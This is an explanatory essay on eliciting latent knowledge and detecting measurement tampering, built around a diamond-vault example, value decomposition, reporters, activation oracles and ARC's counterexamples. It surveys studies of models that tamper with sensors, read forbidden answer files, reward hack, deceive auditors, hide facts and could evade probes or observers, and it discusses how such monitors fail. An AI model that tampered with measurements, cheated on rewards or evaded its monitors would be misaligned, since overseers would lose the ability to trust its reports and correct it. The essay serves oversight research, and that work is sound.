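Trusting only short experiments assumes that exposing real tampering takes fewer steps than faking evidence of it. The Alignment Research Center's hypothetical counterexample is an AI that spends 10N + 100 steps on tampering that takes N steps to expose. Exposing 200 steps of tampering takes 10 steps, while exposing 1,100 steps of tampering takes 100. Faking the evidence from scratch may take fewer than 100 steps, in which case the most thoroughly altered vault would look the safest.

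### Experiments on detecting tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes a benchmark that Redwood Research built for this problem. It uses short programs in which a protector and a robber act on a vault containing a diamond. Three measurements then check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the protector rewrites the shine and description checks so that they always pass, and the robber then takes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard.

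A small language model learned to predict the measurements. The task was then to separate programs in which all three checks pass and the diamond is there from those in which they pass and it is gone. A perfect forecast is the same for both groups, so any signal has to come from the forecast's errors, such as lower confidence when the diamond is gone, or from the model's activations.

Some of the methods trained probes on those activations without labels for the hidden thefts. One used cases where tampering partly failed, so that the measurements disagreed, as its examples of tampering. Another learned to distinguish passing programs in a simple, trusted set from passing programs in general, in the hope that fakes would differ more from the trusted programs than genuine passes would.

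On the vault programs, four methods beat simple baselines. According to the paper's text, none of them came close to a probe trained on the true answers, but according to its summary table, all four did. On stories about an AI that may deceive its auditor, three probing methods beat the baselines but did far worse than training on true answers, which gave nearly perfect results. On programs that pass their tests but may still be wrong, no method closed much of the gap between the baselines and training on true answers. The researchers created all the discrepancies themselves, so none of these tests involved a model that had learned to tamper.

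*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (late 2026) experiments on models that do cheat, and reports that simple probes detect the cheating easily. The probes use the difference between a model's average activations when it cheats and when it doesn't. Steering the model along directions found in coding tasks also reduced cheating on tasks in ordinary language. The paper does not test models trained to evade probes, which it leaves to future work.

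*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) comes closest to a direct test of the tampering argument. A model has to write arithmetic expressions that reach a target number. It knows only an interval containing the target, and a file that it must not read gives the answer. If it succeeds after n attempts, the reward is

r = 0.8 + 0.2/n

The model can earn the maximum reward of 1 by reading the file, or by working out that the target is always the lowest number in the interval. An accurate critic would give both strategies a value of 1.

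The researchers then made the reward also depend on the model's activations, using a direction associated with reading the file. This cut the rate of file reading to at most 0.004. Models solved the task honestly at a rate of 0.48 to 0.60 when the direction came from their own activations, and 0.71 when it came from a frozen copy of the original model. Removing the cheating attempts from the training data did not reliably prevent cheating. Like other probes, such a direction needs labelled examples, which people can collect for opening a forbidden file but not for a kind of theft that nobody has detected.

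## Using an agent's forecasts to answer questions about the world

An accurate forecast of recorded reward cannot reveal a successful theft, but an agent's forecasts, and the networks that compute them, might still help its owner find out what has happened. They could provide three kinds of help, listed from the easiest to get to the hardest.

| Foothold | Example in the small vault |
|---|---|
| A true number on one fixed question | Screen will earn a camera reward of 10 |
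| A network whose activations hold facts that a reporter could read | Some of the activations differ when a picture covers the camera |
| Honest answers to questions nobody can check | The owner learns that the diamond is gone, although every inspection would pass |

### Splitting one value into several

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that a critic's value estimate, even when accurate, adds essentially nothing to people's understanding of the system. If an AI is considering a change to its own way of thinking, a high value means that it expects reward to follow, but the value could be just as high for a plan to sabotage people's inspection tools as for an improvement they would welcome.

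Designers often build a reward by adding up components that mean different things to them. Byrnes proposed keeping these components separate. A critic can learn a value for each one, and the agent can add the values only when it compares plans. The agent makes the same choices as before, but people can see how much each component contributes to a plan's value. In the language of successor features, the reward components are the features.

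Suppose the vault's reward also subtracts 0.1 for each step that a motor runs, and Screen needs a motor at every step to hold up the picture. Guard needs no motor and is still worth 9, while Screen is worth 10 − 1, which is also 9. The two plans have the same total value but different components. However, a better lock that never failed and ran a motor at every step would have the same components as Screen, so the components still don't show which plan involves a theft.

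Byrnes also wanted people to be able to change an AI's motivation quickly. If designers remove a component from the reward, an ordinary critic keeps predicting it until temporal-difference learning has corrected the critic's values state by state. If the critic has a separate value for each component, designers can drop the removed component from the total at once.

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues tested this kind of critic in their 2022 paper *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their agent, SAC-D, is a version of SAC whose critic has one output per reward component. A simple version of SAC-D did worse than SAC, partly because it took the lower of two critics' estimates for each component separately. The corrected version takes all its estimates from the critic whose total across components is lower. It slightly outperformed SAC overall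 on eight simulated control tasks when combined with a training method that balances conflicts between components.

To measure how much component i affects a decision, MacGlashan and colleagues compare how the total value changes with the action when the component is included and when it is left out:

Influence of i = ‖∇ₐQ − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ‖

Here Q₋ᵢ is the total without component i. A component can be large and still have no influence if the agent will receive it whatever the agent does.

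The separate forecasts helped to find faults. In a spacecraft-landing task, the forecast of the landing reward stayed flat after touchdown, although the reward was getting closer. The simulator gave the reward only after many more steps, and nothing the agent observed changed during that time. Adding the time since the craft stopped moving to the agent's observations improved the forecast. In a walking task, the penalty for falling dominated the agent's early decisions, and it tended to stand still. Starting that penalty at a hundredth of its full weight and raising it gradually produced more forward movement early in training.

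These forecasts help people understand an agent, but MacGlashan and colleagues warn that they are the agent's beliefs and not ground truth. For example, some forecasts of the crash penalty were positive, which a penalty cannot be. Like successor features, the components also describe only the current policy, even if designers change the weights as Byrnes suggested.

Newer methods split a value by time. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) uses the fact that the expected sum of rewards equals the sum of the expected rewards, so a critic can forecast the reward at each future step separately. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits the value by both time and component. Guard and the brief camera fault both have a value of 9, but a critic of this kind would distinguish them, because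 Guard has an expected reward of 0.9 at every step, while the camera fault has 0 at the first step and 1 at every later one. The forecasts are still of recorded reward, so they would not reveal the actual situation behind the camera's picture.

### Attaching a reporter to the critic or the policy

To learn facts that the agent's outputs don't include, people could attach a reporter to the agent and train the reporter on scenes they understand, as in the SmartVault example. If the critic and policy share a trunk, the reporter can read that trunk. If they are separate, it can read either or both. Reading both gives it access to facts contained in only one of them, but also to more signals that happen to match the training answers.

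A critic may not retain the information people want. Consider a critic that receives two signals, each 0 or 1: c for whether the camera shows the diamond, and d for whether the scale registers its weight. If the picture never changes, the value is 10c, and the critic can compute it with a single internal activation equal to c. Suppose people train a reporter on this activation using scenes without tampering, where c and d always match. The rule "the diamond is there if the activation is 1" gets every training answer right. Under Screen, c is 1 and d is 0, so a reporter using this rule says the diamond is there. Better labels would not help, because the activation equals c regardless of d.

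Keeping d doesn't lower the critic's training loss, though training doesn't specifically remove d either. Traces of d may survive in the early layers of a larger network, but once a layer has lost the information, later layers that take input only from that layer cannot recover it.

A general value function that predicts the weight on the pedestal would help here even if nobody looked at its output. If it shared the critic's trunk, training it would push the trunk to keep d, which a reporter could then use. Designers can therefore choose forecasts partly for the facts a network must represent to make them.

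In experiments on language models, a reporter could sometimes read facts that the models did not state. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model gave answers suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. Reading the models' internals helped an auditor guess the hidden facts, though methods that used only inputs and outputs worked better.

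Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tested a more general reporter on models of this kind. An activation oracle is a language model trained further to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Its training used about a million examples, such as questions about hidden instructions and exercises in guessing the words before or after a passage. It identified 59% of secret instructions, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method, and 21% of secret words, compared with 4%.

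These secrets are a favourable case because a model has to represent a fact to act on it, but the vault's agent can carry out Screen without representing where the diamond went. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also describes blind spots, where an oracle does not report a concept that is present in the activations. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check.

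### An inspector's report as a cumulant

General value functions offer another way to build a reporter. The owner could train a set of them to predict outcomes people can record, such as an inspector reporting that the diamond is present. In that case, the terminal value would be 1 if the inspector makes that report and 0 otherwise. With enough of these forecasts, the set could cover many of the owner's questions.

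What it would learn to forecast is the report. Let p be the probability that the diamond is there, t the probability that the inspector reports a diamond that is there, and f the probability that the inspector reports one that isn't. The correct forecast is

P(report) = pt + (1 − p)f

For a perfect inspector, t is 1 and f is 0, so the forecast equals p. If a thief leaves a copy that always fools the inspector, f is 1 and the forecast is 1 even when p is 0.

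A direct translator would report p, which is what the owner wants, whereas a human simulator would predict the inspector's conclusion. If the inspectors were right in every training case, both would fit the training data equally well, which is the original ELK problem. If the inspectors sometimes made mistakes, training favours the simulator. For example, if a copy fools the inspector in one inspection in 100, a network that always output the truth would have an average squared error of 0.01, while one that correctly predicted every report would have none.

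The bank is worse than an ordinary reporter in one respect. Its correct forecast for the plan with the copy is 1 by definition, so the network would output the 0 that an owner hopes for only if it made a forecasting error.

One could train a model on reports from increasingly careful inspectors, then ask it what an ideal inspector would report. The Alignment Research Center considered this idea among the entries for its ELK prize and objected that the model could learn to imitate an inspector who is somewhat better than any in the data but can still be fooled. Labelling each report with the inspector's skill would discourage this, but the model might then behave badly when given a skill level that never occurred in training.

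In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried such labels in a small experiment. A language model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. The prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was, and more suggestible evaluators gave higher rewards for agreeing with wrong answers. When the prompt specified a suggestibility of 0%, which did not appear in training, the model agreed with 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels.

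That is a large improvement on average, but three of the nine training runs failed to produce it. The model presumably already knew how to add single digits, so it mainly had to stop agreeing. An ideal diamond inspector would have to detect copies that nobody in the training data had detected.

### Which prize counterexamples apply to forecasts

Several prize entries tried to penalise human simulators based on patterns in their answers. A human simulator gives the same answers for any two worlds that produce the same footage, so one idea was that training could reward answers that vary with the predictor's activations. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a reporter that uses the activations as random numbers to pick a world that fits the footage, then describes that world.

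This counterexample also applies to a reporter attached to a critic or policy, but not to a general value function, whose error would rise if it guessed at random. Rewarding sensitivity still fails for a general value function, because two plans with the same chance of passing inspection have the same correct forecast, and pushing their forecasts apart makes at least one of them wrong.

Checking forecasts for consistency also fails to distinguish what is true from what an inspector will report. General value functions already have to satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman equation. For a question settled at the end of a run, this equation requires the current forecast to equal the expected value of the next one. The probability that the diamond will be there and the probability that the inspector will say it is there both satisfy this condition exactly.

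A more demanding test is to intervene on the predictor. People change its activations as little as possible until the reporter changes one answer, rerun the later steps of the computation, and check whether the reporter's other answers still make sense together. In the counterexample, a bad reporter passes by treating any change in one part of the activations as a code for an imaginary situation and answering as a human would in that situation. This test is even less promising for a critic, because rerunning the critic's later steps produces a value but no predicted events to compare.

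Other proposals have similar problems.

| Proposal | Counterexample | What happens with forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Require answers to change smoothly | A tiny change in a ball's momentum can greatly change where it ends up | Applies: a slightly weaker lock can change the correct value from 10 to 0 |
| Penalise reading many activations | Predicting a human's belief may need fewer activations than finding the truth | Applies, and the critic may lack the activations that finding the truth needs |
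| Compress the activations first | An efficient summary may record what humans would believe | Applies: a critic may already have kept only what affects reward |
| Select reporters that agree | They may all be human simulators | Applies: accurate forecasts of the same report agree |
| Reward answers that help another AI | The reporter can encode information in its wording or in answers nobody can check | Applies to written answers, but not to a forecast trained only for accuracy |

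The last row is relevant to natural language autoencoders, a method for describing activations in words without labelled answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input from a summary. If the summary is text, its wording could in principle carry information that a human reader would miss.

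### Looking for the reason behind a forecast

ARC later shifted its focus from what a reporter answers to why a model makes its predictions. Paul Christiano explains the approach in *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022). The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and a glider is a pattern of five cells that travels diagonally. In his example, scientists who know nothing about gliders see only two sensors, A and B, each of which fires on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps, but it does so on 0.01%, a hundred times as often.

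The scientists train a model that reproduces this pattern, then look for an argument, based on the model's computation, for why the pattern is common. Treating every cell as independent does not explain it. Adding the possibility that a glider forms, meets no obstacle and passes both sensors gives a rate of 0.004%, which is much closer to the actual rate.

If an argument explains nearly all of the correlation in a model's training data but doesn't cover a new case, the model's prediction for that case may have a different cause. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies this to a diamond watched by cameras. In ordinary data, the cameras keep showing a diamond because it stays where it is. If the model predicts the same footage because someone will tamper with the cameras, that explanation doesn't cover the prediction.

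A bank of forecasts would contain correlations that one could try to explain. When the forecasts for the vault's camera and scale are both high, one could check whether they are high for the usual reason. This could in principle distinguish Guard from a plan that puts a picture in front of the camera and an equal weight on the scale, which an alarm based on the forecasts' values could not do. But the check works only if the network computes the two forecasts differently under the two plans, and a network that never represented the diamond may not.

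The method can also raise false alarms. A glider made by an unusual mechanism is still a glider, but the original explanation may not cover it. A new robot that moves the diamond safely could cause the same problem. Christiano hoped to solve this by looking for the latest common cause of the two sensor readings, but was not sure this would work. The method would also reject an atom-by-atom copy of a strawberry, because the copy gets its properties from a copying machine rather than from growing on a plant. Christiano thinks this is the right result, and an owner who cares about having the original diamond would probably agree.

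Nobody can yet find such explanations for a large network. In *Returning to ARC*, written in 2026, the executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI. The director thinks it less likely than not that gradient descent can find explanations about as easily as it finds the behaviour to be explained. ARC has done little recent work on using explanations to define what training should reward, because finding explanations at all is the likely bottleneck. One of its current projects is a contest to estimate the behaviour of small networks with random weights. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who worked at ARC for over a year explains why they became sceptical of its programme.

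### Why real networks may favour translation

ARC's counterexamples show how training a reporter could go wrong, but optimists argue that ordinary training may avoid these failures. Even Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that the most natural way for a reporter to answer is to translate what the predictor already understands. Simulating a human instead would require an extra model of what humans notice and how they make mistakes.

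Harris and colleagues give evidence for this view. Networks trained by gradient descent tend to fit simple functions first, so if a language model already has a clear internal concept of truth, using it may be simpler than learning the labellers' errors. In a 2023 study by Burns and colleagues, strong models trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some of its mistakes. They corrected more of them after extra unlabelled training on the subject, which fits the idea that a clearer concept is easier to use. But they also copied some mistakes, and errors that follow a simple pattern, such as agreeing with the user, may be especially easy to learn.

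Some optimists also expect a system that learns honesty early to stay honest, because each later improvement requires only a small update. The Alignment Research Center replies that a predictor may develop a second, very different way of making predictions. Translating the second method honestly would then require an entirely new component, and it might be easier to add a human simulator for that method instead.

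Recent experiments support both sides. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that training without human labels matched or exceeded human supervision on various tasks, including training a general assistant. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that standard tests are too easy because truth is often the most prominent feature in the data. They tested methods that use no labels and methods that learn from easier, labelled questions.

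In one test, the methods had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points. On politicians' statements, nearly all the methods tracked political leaning more closely than factual accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy. Canavan and colleagues point out that such failures could go unnoticed where nobody has the right answers.

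*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the strongest positive result. The researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter model in a second role, the observer, which answers questions about what the model does as an assistant. Some questions ask what the assistant will do next, or what it would do if the prompt changed, and the researchers find the correct answers by running the assistant. In effect, the observer learns to make many forecasts about one policy, each specified by a question in ordinary language.

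They then tested it on problems it had not been trained on, including flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. The scores are AUROCs, so random guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Training the assistant to be honest, then asking it | 0.864 |
| A more capable model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the original assistant | 0.776 |
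| Two other models given the observer's training data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The last row is evidence that sharing the assistant's weights helps, since the other two models were larger and had the same data. So training on checkable questions can improve answers to quite different ones. But the researchers could check the test questions too, and one test had only 40 cases. They say the observer may just have learned to predict the assistant's behaviour well, without access to anything that behaviour doesn't reveal. They advise against training the assistant on the observer's reports, since that could teach it to evade the observer.

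The optimists' argument is also stronger for language models than for the vault's critic. A language model is trained on a lot of text about diamonds, thieves and cameras, so it probably has a concept of theft that a reporter could translate. A critic trained from scratch on the camera reward may have no such concept, in which case a reporter would have nothing to translate, however strongly its training favoured honesty.
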